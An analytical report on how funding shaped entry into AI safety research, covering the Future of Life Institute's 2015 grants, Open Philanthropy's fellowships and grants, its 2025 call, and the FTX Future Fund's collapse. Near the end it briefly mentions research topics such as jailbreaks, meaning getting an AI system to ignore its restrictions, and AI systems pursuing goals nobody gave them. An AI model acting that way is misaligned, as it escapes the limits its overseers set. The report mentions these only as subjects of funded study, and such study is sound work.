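Dietterich's $200,000 project dealt with one such mistake. An image-recognition system trained on a thousand kinds of object will usually assign anything new to one of them, which is dangerous in a self-driving car. His team scored how unusual each object looked and raised an alarm when the score passed a threshold. To set the threshold without examples of every possible unfamiliar object, they used a large unlabelled sample and an estimate of how many unfamiliar objects it contained. If that estimate isn't too low, the method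 can guarantee with high probability that it will catch, say, 99% of unfamiliar objects. The team presented the result at ICML in 2018, according to *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (Kumar, 2016), a page the institute later updated.

Dietterich was still working on the subject six years after the last of the 2015 grants ended, when his conference talk *AI in Open Worlds* (2024) reviewed what researchers had learned since 2016 about unfamiliar inputs and safety-critical uses of AI. This goes against the pattern that Myers found at the NIH, where the effects of a grant faded after four or five years. But the institute's grant can't fully explain this. Dietterich's website, *Thomas G. Dietterich*, lists DARPA, the NSF and Huawei as other funders of his work on detecting anomalies. His team's first-year report to the institute also mentions an earlier draft of a journal paper on the same subject,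 so some of the research was probably under way before the grant.

Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University used another $200,000 to develop a way for robots to explain their routes. Her team's robots had travelled more than 1,000 kilometres through the university's buildings, often out of sight, and nobody could easily tell why they had taken a particular route. The team wrote software that turned the robots' records into plain English, with more detail for an engineer than for a visitor. According to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Manuela Veloso*, this was a new direction for the group and led to two papers in 2016. Veloso later became head of AI research at the bank JPMorgan Chase. The 2025 papers listed in ML Anthology's *Veloso, Manuela* include work on fairness, privacy in language models and robot hands. Some of that work would count as safety research under a loose definition,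 but little of it follows from the 2015 project.

The case of Stefano Ermon, then an assistant professor at Stanford, shows how hard it can be to tell relabelling from real interest. His $250,000 project aimed to make AI systems calculate probabilities more reliably. This can reasonably be called safety research, because if a self-driving car puts the chance of another driver cutting in at 1% when it is really 10%, someone may die. The Future of Life Institute's *How Self-Driving Cars Use Probability* lists four papers from the project's first year, all about mathematical techniques for calculating probabilities. *Stefano Ermon*, a profile on the website of the podcast TWIML, lists such techniques as a main subject of his research. An outsider reading the papers would therefore have no particular reason to think that a safety grant had paid for them.

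Ermon's interest nevertheless seems to have grown. After a second conference organised by the institute, he told Conn (2017), in *Stefano Ermon Interview*, that the technical sessions felt like "the beginning of a new research area". In 2018 he won another $100,000, this time to work on inferring the goals of several interacting agents from their behaviour, which is much closer to the usual concerns of AI safety. By 2025 Stanford University's list of his publications included work on diffusion models, which generate images and other data, and he had co-founded a company called Inception. Of the five, he comes closest to being a professor who took up a new subject for a few years because of a grant.

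These five were prominent researchers, and four of them had university positions that would have outlasted any grant. The programme may have made more difference to the students it helped to pay, but the institute didn't publish what they went on to do. Dietterich's website lists where many of his former students went, often to universities or companies such as Google, Boeing and Nvidia. But the list covers decades of students and doesn't show who worked on the safety project.

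### The second round and the funding cliff

The three-year grants were due to end on 31 August 2018. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, an overview published in February 2017, credited them with starting a growth in small technical projects in 2016 and warned of a "funding cliff" when they ran out. It said one possible benefit was that larger research centres might hire the people the projects had trained. It advised donors not to give up other urgent opportunities to fill the gap, since new funders might appear in time.

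The Future of Life Institute ran a second competition, with grants starting on 1 September 2018, the day after the first ones ended. The institute's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) explained that the field had expanded considerably since 2015, but that many of the new groups worked on immediate problems. The institute therefore limited the new round to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can outperform people at all intellectual tasks. It kept the 15% cap on overheads and the rule against recasting old research, and lowered the expected grant size to between $50,000 and $400,000.

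In a later round, 181 teams asked for $47 million, and ten of them shared $2 million from Musk's original pledge, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019). The institute had said in 2015 that it would have $4 million left for later work. One in 18 applicants won a grant, down from about one in eight in 2015.

Fewer teams applied even though the field had grown, most likely because the narrower topic excluded much of the work on weapons, jobs and the reliability of ordinary software that the first call had included. The small budgets of 2015 may also have deterred some researchers, and others may have found different funders. The average request fell from about $350,000 to $260,000.

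Only Ermon and Evans led projects in both rounds. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) names the other eight project leaders, including Marcus Hutter, a theorist of general intelligence at the Australian National University, and Allan Dafoe, who ran a programme on the governance of AI. The second round therefore did little to support the first grantees after their funding ran out. It is unknown how many of the other 35 applied again, so the turnover could reflect a loss of interest, the change of topic or the low chance of winning a grant.

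The end of the grants threatened professors' projects more than their careers. Dietterich could continue with government and company funding, and Veloso had a salary from a university and later from a bank. People who depended on grants for their income were at much greater risk, but by 2018 they could apply to Open Philanthropy, which had begun to fund AI safety researchers directly.

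## Open Philanthropy's support for professors, doctoral students and student groups

After contributing to the 2015 competition, Open Philanthropy started its own programme. From 2016 it funded professors, doctoral students, student organisers and an AI developer. Its main grants ran for three to five years, long enough for a professor to hire a doctoral student, which the Future of Life Institute's yearly payments had made difficult.

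### What was scarce

According to Open Philanthropy's 2015 review, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, very few researchers worked on the subject, and hardly any had real expertise in machine learning. The existing organisations were also small. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the mathematics of safe AI, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford each had about $1 million a year. The review raised the idea of funding doctoral and postdoctoral places. It also gave a reason to doubt early spending, which was that other people might do the most important work anyway once the risks became easier to see. A researcher who entered the field because of a grant in 2016 might therefore have entered without one a few years later.

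In his 2016 essay *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky described Open Philanthropy, which he then ran, as shorter of staff time than of money. He saw few good grants ready to make. Some existing organisations could have used much more money, but most had ties to effective altruism and their staff had little contact with mainstream AI research. University departments had the expertise but gave researchers little reason to use it on safety.

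Karnofsky chose field-building, which means funding the growth of a field rather than a particular result, partly because nobody could know in 2016 which research would matter 20 years later. Even if the early work proved useless, the people who had done it would know the subject. He also thought donors were well placed to support a field patiently while it grew.

Open Philanthropy sought feedback on its plans from AI researchers it didn't know well, and looked for sceptics in particular. By the time Karnofsky wrote, it had asked 35 for a conversation and spoken to 25, most of them tenure-track academics or senior researchers in companies. He met fewer strong sceptics than he had expected. Most of the 25 broadly supported the plans but had never spent much time on the subject. The sample was probably more sympathetic than the field, since a few prominent researchers whom Open Philanthropy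 suspected of scepticism declined to talk. Still, most of these researchers weren't moving into safety, so it is hard to argue that the funding was a response to their entering the field.

A year later, Dewey (2017) explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* that a new research field needs professors who can take students, students who want to study the topic and workshops where they can meet, and that each is hard to get without the others. Academic AI already had people with the right technical skills, so Dewey thought money could help directly. He saw no comparable academic base for policy work and admitted that Open Philanthropy wasn't sure how to build that field. He also liked field growth as a goal because a funder can measure it, whereas nobody can compare the long-run future with and without a grant.

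Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* reports that staff time and a shortage of good opportunities still affected spending in 2020. It lists seven grants that at least partly supported policy work in 2018, two in 2019 and 17 in 2020. One of the 2019 grants was $55 million to found a policy centre at Georgetown University, so the number of grants is a poor guide to the amount of money. These swings also make it hard to match a year's funding with that year's new researchers.

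### Russell's centre and other professors

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley under Stuart Russell. Seven other professors joined him, including Tom Griffiths, a psychologist at Berkeley, and computer scientists at Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan.

Russell was already committed to AI safety before the grant. Open Philanthropy considered him more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any mainstream academic of similar seniority. He already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation, but he didn't plan to announce a centre without substantial new money. The grant therefore probably determined whether the centre opened in 2016, though not what Russell worked on. He had also applied to the National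 Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million, so the centre might have opened later without Open Philanthropy.

The grant came to $1.1 million a year, less than the $1.5 million to $2 million Russell thought the centre could spend in its first year. Divided among eight professors, it was worth about $140,000 each, so it can't have paid for much of their own time. It probably had more effect on entry through the students and postdoctoral researchers they hired. Open Philanthropy hoped that a centre would also make it easier for curious researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps build a career in it.

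Staff gave even odds that after two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with one or more of their technical advisers. They were evidently satisfied with its progress. *UC Berkeley*, a page on the website of Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, lists a further $200,000 in 2019 for graduate and postdoctoral research. In 2021 the centre received another five-year grant, which Good Ventures now lists at $11,955,246, bringing the total to $17.7 million. The first grant created new places, while the later ones did more to sustain an established group and let it train more students.

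Open Philanthropy also granted $2.4 million over four years to Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues in Montreal. Dewey hoped to involve the students due to arrive there that autumn. For other professors, Open Philanthropy started with planning grants and long conversations about shared interests. Given Myers's findings, this was a sensible use of staff time, because a conversation can identify a project that requires only a small change in a professor's research direction.

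Open Philanthropy also held a workshop for grantees and possible grantees. Dewey reported that they quickly engaged with the problems and explored ideas similar to their earlier work from an angle closer to his own concerns. Some may have been starting to change research topics, but relabelling existing work would look much the same at that stage, and Dewey was judging a programme he ran.

### The fellowship for doctoral students

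A grant to a professor pays for safety research by students only if the professor wants to supervise it. From 2018 the Open Phil AI Fellowship paid doctoral students directly. According to *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021), the 2021 round covered tuition and a stipend of $40,000 a year for up to five years, with the possibility of renewal.

Open Philanthropy's announcement of its first class of AI fellows, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, reports more than 180 applicants for seven places. Applications had doubled by 2020, and the 2021 class was the hardest to get into. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists a larger class in 2022.

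| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Total award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | More than 180 | 7 | $1,245,000 |
| 2019 | More than 175 | 8 | $2,325,000 |
| 2020 | More than 380 | 10 | $2,300,000 |
| 2021 | 397 | 4 | $1,000,000 |
| 2022 | – | 11 | $1,840,000 |

The five classes had 40 fellows and cost $8.7 million, or about $218,000 per fellow. In the first four classes, about one in 39 applications succeeded.

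Some of these figures changed after the awards. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* entry for 2018 originally listed a total of $1,135,000. For 2021, Good Ventures first announced five fellows and $1.3 million. Open Philanthropy later reduced this to four fellows and $1 million, but its page still profiles all five, so one may have withdrawn or found other funding. Such revisions help explain why published totals for Open Philanthropy's spending differ.

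The fellows' earlier interests varied widely. The first class included Noam Brown, whose program Libratus had beaten top poker players, and Felix Berkenkamp, who wanted robots to learn safely in unfamiliar surroundings. In 2019 Open Philanthropy chose Smitha Milli, who studied how a system could learn what people want when they behave irrationally, and Aidan Gomez, who was trying to scale neural networks towards trillions of parameters. In 2020 it chose Dan Hendrycks, who was already researching AI safety, and Cody Coleman, who wanted to make machine learning cheaper.

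About 18 of the 30 profiles from 2018 to 2021 mention safety, reliability, robustness, human values or interpretability (the study of how AI systems work inside). Only five mention learning people's values, goals or preferences, or aligning systems with them, which was the main concern of Russell's centre. The count is rough, and some students may have chosen their words to suit the funder, since the profiles appeared on its website. If the count is about right, Open Philanthropy paid roughly $380,000 for each fellow with an interest close to safety, many of whom would have had that interest anyway.

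The fellowship probably did more to support and steer interested students than to recruit new ones. Nearly all the fellows were already doing AI research or about to start a doctorate in AI, and Open Philanthropy selected them partly for their interest in AI's long-term effects. Bergal also invited applications from students who already had funding but liked the fellowship's mission and community. The award might still have freed some of these students from projects tied to their supervisors' grants. But fellows had a "broad mandate" to choose their research, so winning a place didn't mean they had entered AI safety.

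Some of the best-known fellows later took very different jobs. Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, Gomez co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, and Brown joined OpenAI to work on reasoning. In these three cases, the student's earlier research predicted their later career better than the fellowship did. It is unknown what the applicants who narrowly missed a place did next.

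### MIRI and OpenAI

Open Philanthropy also supported people who had entered the field long before. It gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, despite strong reservations about the institute's research, and in 2017 it granted another $3.75 million over three years. MIRI's researchers were already working on AI safety, so the grants mainly gave them more time before their money ran out.

Open Philanthropy's largest early grant went to OpenAI, then a nonprofit that worked mostly on making AI more capable. When OpenAI asked about money for safety research, Open Philanthropy proposed a wider partnership. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million over three years. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversaw its safety and governance work.

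Open Philanthropy (2017) justified the grant more by this influence than by the work it would fund. It also expected a partnership with a leading AI developer to make safety research more respectable and improve the career options of people who wanted to do it. Both effects could bring in researchers who never received a grant. But the money was for OpenAI's general use, so there is no reliable way to tell how many safety researchers it paid for.

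Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that OpenAI was mainly getting an endorsement as a safety organisation. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. That is plausible, since the 2015 and 2016 awards totalled less than $8 million. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties when it announced the grant.

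Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI can badly distort an estimate of how elastic entry is with respect to funding. Open Philanthropy's AI safety awards rose roughly 560%, from about $6.6 million in 2016 to $43 million in 2017, but only doubled if the OpenAI grant is excluded. If the number of researchers had grown by 50% in response, the apparent elasticity would be 0.09 with the grant and 0.5 without it. Spreading each award over the years it covers would reduce the distortion, but an analyst would still have to decide how much of OpenAI's general budget counts as safety spending.

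### Student groups and career changes

Open Philanthropy also tried to reach people while they were choosing a career. It supported 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good through their work, and in 2020 it funded scholarships related to AI policy. It has offered academics money to develop university courses, and it has supported student groups and individuals who wanted to move into AI safety from other work. In 2023, Nitasha Tiku of the Washington Post reported that one fellowship could pay student leaders up to $80,000 a year.

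Student groups are more likely to create interest in AI safety than career-change grants, which mainly help people who are already interested. Most group members receive no salary, but they can read and argue about AI risk with people who take it seriously. A donor who pays the organiser is therefore paying for persuasion, which may change the plans of students who never receive any of the money.

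Open Philanthropy looked for evidence of such effects in a survey it ran between September and November 2020. It covered about 200 people, most of whom were involved or interested in longtermist work, meaning work to improve the distant future. AI safety is a large part of this, but so is preventing pandemics, for example. Eli Rose, in *Introduction & Takeaways*, reports how much of the increase in their expected good to the world respondents credited to different influences:

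- Among 34 organisations, writings and groups that the survey named, organisations received 60–70% of the credit, writings 20–30%, and meetup groups and discussion platforms 10–20%.
- On a different question that also allowed for individual people, organisations received about 40%, conversations and other direct contact with individuals 30%, writings 15%, and groups and platforms 10%.
- University groups received 65–75% of the credit that went to groups. Those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone received 40–55%.

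University groups therefore received at most about 15% of the credit among the 34 items (75% of 20%). That share is modest, but student groups can be cheap to run, and they may also lead people to the organisations and books that received more credit.

On average, respondents first heard about effective altruism or similar ideas at age 20, which suggests that many became interested well before they could have applied for a research grant. This is some evidence that research money didn't create their interest. Funding could still have influenced them earlier, because donors, including Open Philanthropy, paid for several of the organisations that respondents credited most, such as 80,000 Hours.

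The survey can't establish whether respondents would have entered the field without Open Philanthropy's support. Open Philanthropy invited mostly people whom its staff or advisers knew and considered promising. Rose acknowledges that the answers are largely success stories and reveal little about people who lost interest or might have joined under other conditions. Some respondents had received money from Open Philanthropy or might hope to, so they had reason to speak well of the projects it supported and little reason to tell it that they had entered the field for the money. The survey also asked what had increased respondents' impact, and an organisation can increase the impact of someone who would have reached the same job without it.

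### The charge of manufactured interest

Some critics think this spending creates a community that shares its donors' beliefs. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a network whose members share ideas about what is true and important. They argue that its recruitment and research reinforce each other, citing online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. Tiku reported that donors, prominently Open Philanthropy, were paying to interest students at Stanford and other elite universities in the danger of rogue AI. Critics worried that this drew attention away from the harm AI was already doing.

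Open Philanthropy's own accounts of its work support part of this charge. Dewey said that the research problems Open Philanthropy cared about most were "a little bit unusual", which was why its staff spent so much time talking to professors before making grants. The fellowship selected students partly for their interest in those problems and brought them together once or twice a year. Karnofsky acknowledged the danger that close advisers and effective altruists would form an echo chamber that reinforced the funder's views. He also worried that people paid to discuss the misuse of AI would have an incentive to draw as much attention to it as possible.

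Concern about AI risk, however, predates most of the funding. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute existed long before Open Philanthropy began funding the subject, and Russell was speaking about it publicly before the first grants. The researchers Karnofsky consulted in 2016 were also more sympathetic to this concern than he had expected, when very few of them could have received a safety grant. Open Philanthropy also didn't require everyone it funded to agree with it. In policy, it was willing to fund useful work by people with no interest in transformative AI, its term for AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

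The survey also gives some reason to doubt that student groups were essential. Groups at Oxford and Cambridge received much of the credit, while Rose singled out MIT as a place where groups could have achieved far more. Yet MIT produced about twice as many respondents per undergraduate as either Oxford or Cambridge. The figures include only about 15 people from MIT, and a technical university may attract more students who care about AI. Still, they suggest that students could enter such work without a strong local group.

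It is unclear whether the grant to Bengio's institute drew him into AI safety. He became one of the most prominent scientists warning about AI in 2023, six years after the grant. A researcher of his standing had plenty of other funding and no obvious need to adopt a donor's opinions. But the grant may have exposed him and his students to arguments about AI risk sooner.

The critics' stronger claim is that money shaped the field's priorities. Open Philanthropy openly chose topics and looked for people to work on them, so research on its favourite problems very likely grew faster than it otherwise would have. Public funders do this too, as the NIH does with its targeted calls. There is much less evidence that researchers came to believe in AI risk because someone paid them. If money did create belief, it most plausibly did so through student groups, but the fact that a donor funded a persuasive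 argument doesn't show whether the argument was good.

### The 2025 request for proposals

By 2025 Open Philanthropy was inviting far more researchers to move into AI safety. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months through *A Call for AI Safety Research*, about six times the total awarded in the 2015 competition, and offered to spend substantially more if the proposals were good enough. The call encouraged applications even from people who had "barely thought about" its topics. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, due by 15 April, and could ask for anything from computing credits to money to start a new organisation.

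The call was also more specific than the one in 2015. Open Philanthropy (2025) described 21 research areas, starred its favourites and warned that it would set a high bar for some of the others. The starred topics included jailbreaks, which are ways of getting an AI system to ignore its restrictions. Many computer scientists already worked on such attacks and could apply without changing subject much. A funder can use a detailed list to exclude unrelated work, but can't tell from it which applicants would have studied jailbreaks with other money.

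Open Philanthropy says that applicants it asked to revise their ideas had until 15 July to resubmit. The extra time could have been most useful to newcomers, who are less likely to know what a safety funder wants. Open Philanthropy also had separate calls for projects to increase the number of people working on AI risk.

The awards went to people at different stages of entry into AI safety research. Redwood Research, a nonprofit already devoted to AI safety, received $1.1 million. Good Ventures records that the money was for collaborations with outside researchers, some of whom may have been new to the field. Huan Sun, an associate professor of computer science at Ohio State University, won two grants for research on the risk that AI systems will pursue goals nobody gave them, according to a university notice reposted by Granted AI, a funding directory. The university announced the grants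 in September 2025, so it is too early to know whether professors like Sun will stay with the subject.

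## The FTX Future Fund and its collapse in 2022

The FTX Future Fund operated from February to November 2022 and promised money for AI safety at a rate comparable to Open Philanthropy's. The money disappeared within days because of fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, so the Fund's collapse is the closest the field has come to a test of what happens when funding suddenly stops.

### Fast money

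The Fund was part of the charitable arm of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange. According to the EA Forum's *Future Fund*, it planned to distribute at least $100 million, and possibly as much as $1 billion, by the end of 2022. Its open call ran for three weeks from 28 February and drew more than 1,700 applications. Staff decided on most of them within about two weeks.

The Fund also experimented with regranting, in which part-time grantmakers could each award a budget on their own judgement. Its *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) describes a first group of 21 regrantors. By April there were more than 100, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. Staff checked their proposals mainly for conflicts of interest and possible harm, and usually approved them within 72 hours. The Fund paid regrantors according to the quality and volume of their grants, which gave them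 a reason to look for people to fund. Even so, more than half had made no grants by mid-June.

*Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for the fund's first four months. The amounts in the table are rounded, so they don't add up exactly.

| How the Fund found the grant | All grants | Total | AI grants | AI total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
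| Open call | 69 | $27 million | 15 | $5 million |
| Fund staff | 25 | $73 million | 1 | $5 million |
| **Total** | **262** | **$132 million** | **76** | **$20 million** |

By one count, the FTX Future Fund had made $18.7 million in AI safety grants to named recipients by August 2022, and an estimate puts the full amount at about $32 million. The higher figure is equivalent to roughly $64 million a year, compared with the $46 million or so that Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2023. However, some of the Fund's grants covered several years, and it never paid all that it had promised.

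### Whom the Fund paid to enter

The open call was partly an attempt to attract outsiders. The Fund published a list of project ideas, advertised on Twitter and hoped that technology founders who had read about risks to humanity's future would start something new, but few did. Beckstead and colleagues report that most of the applications they liked came from people already working in the Fund's areas or from the effective altruism community. Many other applicants seemed to have forced their projects to fit those areas, which suggests that some were relabelling their work.

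The offer of a lot of money did not, by itself, bring in many new people, but the Fund gave them very little time to apply. One reader pointed out that three weeks was short for someone with a full-time job and no contacts in the field. Another, who followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter, did not hear about the Fund until mid-April, after the call had closed.

One exception was Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University. The Fund awarded $1.5 million for Levine, his students and collaborators to work on the theory of AI alignment, meaning how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It described the application as one it might not otherwise have considered. Levine was still working on the subject in 2026, several years after the Fund collapsed, and was trying to recruit other mathematicians. Nobody can say whether he would have changed subject without the offer.

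The regrantors mostly reached people at an earlier stage. They made more than 30 grants of $1,450 to $175,000 for training or changing careers. Andi Peng, for example, received $42,600 for salary and computing power, and Thomas Kwa received $37,500 for AI safety research. More than 20 university students got between $3,000 and $20,000 for summer research or study, mainly in AI safety. The Fund also offered up to $490,000 for a nine-week summer course on machine learning and safety with up to 100 students, or about $4,900 per student.

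The typical newcomer supported by the Fund was therefore a student or recent graduate whom a regrantor knew or had noticed. These people were probably already interested in the subject, and the grant gave them time to pursue it.

The clearest example of a grant changing someone's career comes from biosecurity. A regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity policy full time. Leach also had an offer from a law firm and had to decide soon. The Fund approved $175,000 within 24 hours, and he took the grant. The Fund chose this story to show the value of speed, so it is unlikely to be typical. Leach's case fits the view that funding lets people work on subjects that already interest them, since he had written about biological weapons before anyone offered to pay him.

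Much of the AI money went to organisations that already existed. Ought, a research group, received $5 million to build Elicit, a research assistant based on a language model. AI Impacts, one of the Future of Life Institute's grantees in 2015, was promised up to $250,000 to repeat a survey of AI experts. In July the Fund gave Redwood Research $6.6 million. These organisations may have used some of the money to hire newcomers, but the totals give little indication of how many.

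The Fund was also in a good position to measure its own effect. Its reviewers scored applications out of ten, and it had partly randomised who became a regrantor and who could only recommend grants. One reader suggested assessing the rejected applicants a few years later and comparing those just above and just below the cutoff. About 340 applications scored at least six, and the Fund rejected some 280 of them. Following up with those 280 people would have produced much better evidence than the field has now, even though many worked on other subjects. The Fund planned to review its regranting programme in October, and by mid-November it had no staff.

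### Unpaid grants and repayments

The Fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In their resignation letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and that the Fund would probably fail to honour many of its commitments.

Korbinian Kettnaker, a doctoral student in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge, had to drop out when his funding fell through. At least 20 researchers at leading universities had received grants of more than $100,000 each, and university projects more than $13 million in total, according to Reuters figures in CryptoRank's *Academic world in panic as collapse of FTX leaves grants in jeopardy*. These figures cover all the subjects the Fund supported, not just AI safety. Kettnaker's case doesn't show how common such departures were, because reporters are more likely to find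 someone who has left a university than someone who found another grant.

Grantees who had already received their money risked having to return it, because a bankrupt company's estate can try to recover some of the payments the company made before it failed, in order to repay creditors. Grants from the last three months before the bankruptcy were especially exposed, and many recipients had to return them. Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, found researchers trying to pay the money back before anyone could order them to. A researcher with a year's salary in the bank could therefore have had much less than a year of funding, because it wasn't clear that they could safely spend it.

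Open Philanthropy soon invited applications from grantees who had lost their funding and worked on AI risk, biosecurity or building the effective altruism community. It also considered people who had been paid but wanted to set the money aside for FTX's creditors. It judged these applications by the same standard as any others and warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction. It didn't offer to cover grantees if the FTX estate demanded repayment.

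### Higher bars at the remaining funders

Open Philanthropy was also reconsidering its budget. In November it paused most new commitments in the areas it shared with the Future Fund, apart from urgent and especially promising grants. During the pause, which lasted until about the end of December, staff ranked nearly all the grants they had made in the previous 18 months, along with some from FTX's funders, to decide what they could still afford.

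Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023) reports that about 40% of the funder's earlier grantmaking, by value, would clearly have met the new standard. Another 30% would have qualified only under certain conditions, such as taking little staff time to investigate. Karnofsky thought 55% was a reasonable single estimate of the share that would have qualified. He expected to end support for more projects than usual, but to give organisations enough notice to plan.

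The Long-Term Future Fund also became more selective about its small grants. If it had applied its new standard earlier in 2022, it would have rejected 28% of the grants it had made.

FTX's collapse was only one reason for these changes. Open Philanthropy also cited the growing number of people looking for support and the fall in the price of Meta shares, which had reduced its available capital. At one point its assets had fallen by half, before recovering half of the loss. Despite its higher standard, Open Philanthropy expected its total funding in these areas to stay level or rise, because more good projects now lacked a funder.

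### What happened to entry in 2023

If money drives entry, fewer people should have entered AI safety research in 2023. How easy that fall would be to detect depends on its size. In about four months, the Future Fund's regrantors made more than 50 small grants to students and people changing careers, or roughly 150 a year. Some recipients worked on other subjects, some were only studying for a summer, and some would have found other funding. The direct loss to AI safety was therefore probably dozens of entrants a year rather than hundreds. Jobs at organisations that lost funding would add to that.

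Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund kept rising after the collapse. They averaged 35 a month in late 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. This shows that interest in the work survived, but it is poor evidence about entry, because someone who loses one grant and applies for another adds to the count without being new to the field. Bergal (2023) says in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that the collapse itself brought in more applications. The Future Fund had been making about 65 grants a month across all its subjects. If a third of the people who would have received those grants applied to the Long-Term Future Fund instead, they would account for the whole increase of 21 applications a month between 2022 and early 2023.

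New organisations continued to appear. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, started in 2023, and Britain and the United States set up their safety institutes that year. By one count, 24 new safety organisations started in 2024, the most in any year, although recent start-ups are easier to document than older ones. The training programme MATS had seven mentors when the Long-Term Future Fund first supported it in 2022 and 15 about a year later. Safety papers at major conferences rose sharply between 2023 and 2024.

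The field does not appear to be in decline on this evidence. But organisations that started in 2023 may have raised money or made plans before FTX failed, and papers appear long after work on them begins. A yearly headcount would also miss a dip of a few months.

A larger problem with the test is that OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 days after the bankruptcy. People who had never thought much about advanced AI could now try a capable system. If the loss of grants kept 50 people out of the field in 2023 and ChatGPT led 100 others to join, entry would have risen by 50, and an observer who looked only at the total might conclude that funding didn't matter.

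Other donors also replaced part of the lost funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund spent about $30 million on AI safety in 2023, and that April the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI. Most of this money wasn't for individuals starting out, so it did less to replace the Future Fund's small grants than to replace its total funding.

The timing of careers makes the comparison harder still. A student who spent the summer of 2022 on a Future Fund grant might have entered AI safety research in 2023 or later, so the Fund may have raised entry in 2023, when its absence should have reduced it. Its support for younger people would take longer to affect entry. For example, it gave $5 million to the Atlas Fellowship, which paid for scholarships and a summer programme for high school students, few of whom could have become researchers by 2023 even if FTX had survived.

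The scandal also damaged the reputation of effective altruism, with which much of AI safety had close ties. Linch Zhang, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, thought that in one area of policy work, ties to effective altruism had gone from a mild advantage in 2022 to a moderate liability in 2023. If entry had fallen, some people might have stayed away to avoid the association rather than because of the lack of money.

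The collapse rules out only a strong version of the claim that money drives entry. AI safety did not shrink when the Future Fund failed, so the field did not depend on that one donor to maintain its size. But it may have grown more slowly than it would have with the fund's money.

### Good applicants without grants

Better evidence comes from people who wanted to do the work and were waiting for funding. By July 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund was spending about $1 million a month and had just under $1 million left. It put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that met its new, higher standard, even though its managers wanted to support those projects.

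In August its managers appealed for donations. Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh (2023), in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, calculated that the fund needed $6.2 million for the next six months. They expected $700,000 in donations, which Open Philanthropy would match two to one, for a total of $2.1 million. That left a gap of $4.1 million.

Two of the fund's managers described the applications the money would support. Lawrence Chan wanted to fund between a third and a half of a batch of AI safety applications he had reviewed, far more than the budget allowed. Oliver Habryka said that many people who had just finished the MATS programme were applying to continue their research, and that these applications were urgent and better than usual.

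The people Habryka described had already learned about the subject, received some supervision from a mentor and begun a project. More persuasion would have done little for them. They mainly needed an income. If they had to take other jobs while they waited, lack of money was directly reducing the number of researchers.

The managers were trying to raise money, so they had a reason to stress the quality of the applicants they couldn't fund, but they did back up the claim with some detail. *Some more marginal Long-Term Future Fund grants* (Parikh, November 2023) described invented examples of promising projects that the fund had turned down for lack of money, each based on one to three real applications. Readers could judge whether such projects deserved support, though they couldn't check how many there were.

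The worst of the shortage was brief. By 13 September the fund had raised about $1.1 million, which Open Philanthropy's matching increased to $3.3 million. Zhang no longer considered it very short of money for the next six months, although it could still have used more. The shortage had other causes besides FTX. Open Philanthropy had provided at least 40% of the fund's money in 2022, and it was replacing its fixed grants with matching to make the two organisations more independent. Zhang and Parikh also blamed falling technology shares and cryptocurrency prices for reducing individual donations.

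Grantmakers' time was scarce as well. The Long-Term Future Fund received 211 applications in 2020 and 878 in the year to March 2023, but its managers generally worked on it for only three to ten hours a week. After FTX failed, each decision was harder and mattered more to the applicant. One person who applied at the end of April 2023 wrote twice over the next four months without a reply. A delay like that can have the same effect as a rejection for someone deciding whether to leave a job.

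The number of people a fund could support also depended on how much it paid them. Habryka usually started with what a grantee could earn in industry and subtracted 30%, so that capable people could afford to accept but few would apply just for the money. Under this approach, one researcher was to receive $220,000 for a year. At that rate, $1 million would support between four and five researchers, or nine if the stipend were halved. After the collapse, Habryka wondered whether the fund should pay much less so that it could better withstand sudden losses of money, even if some talented people then went elsewhere.

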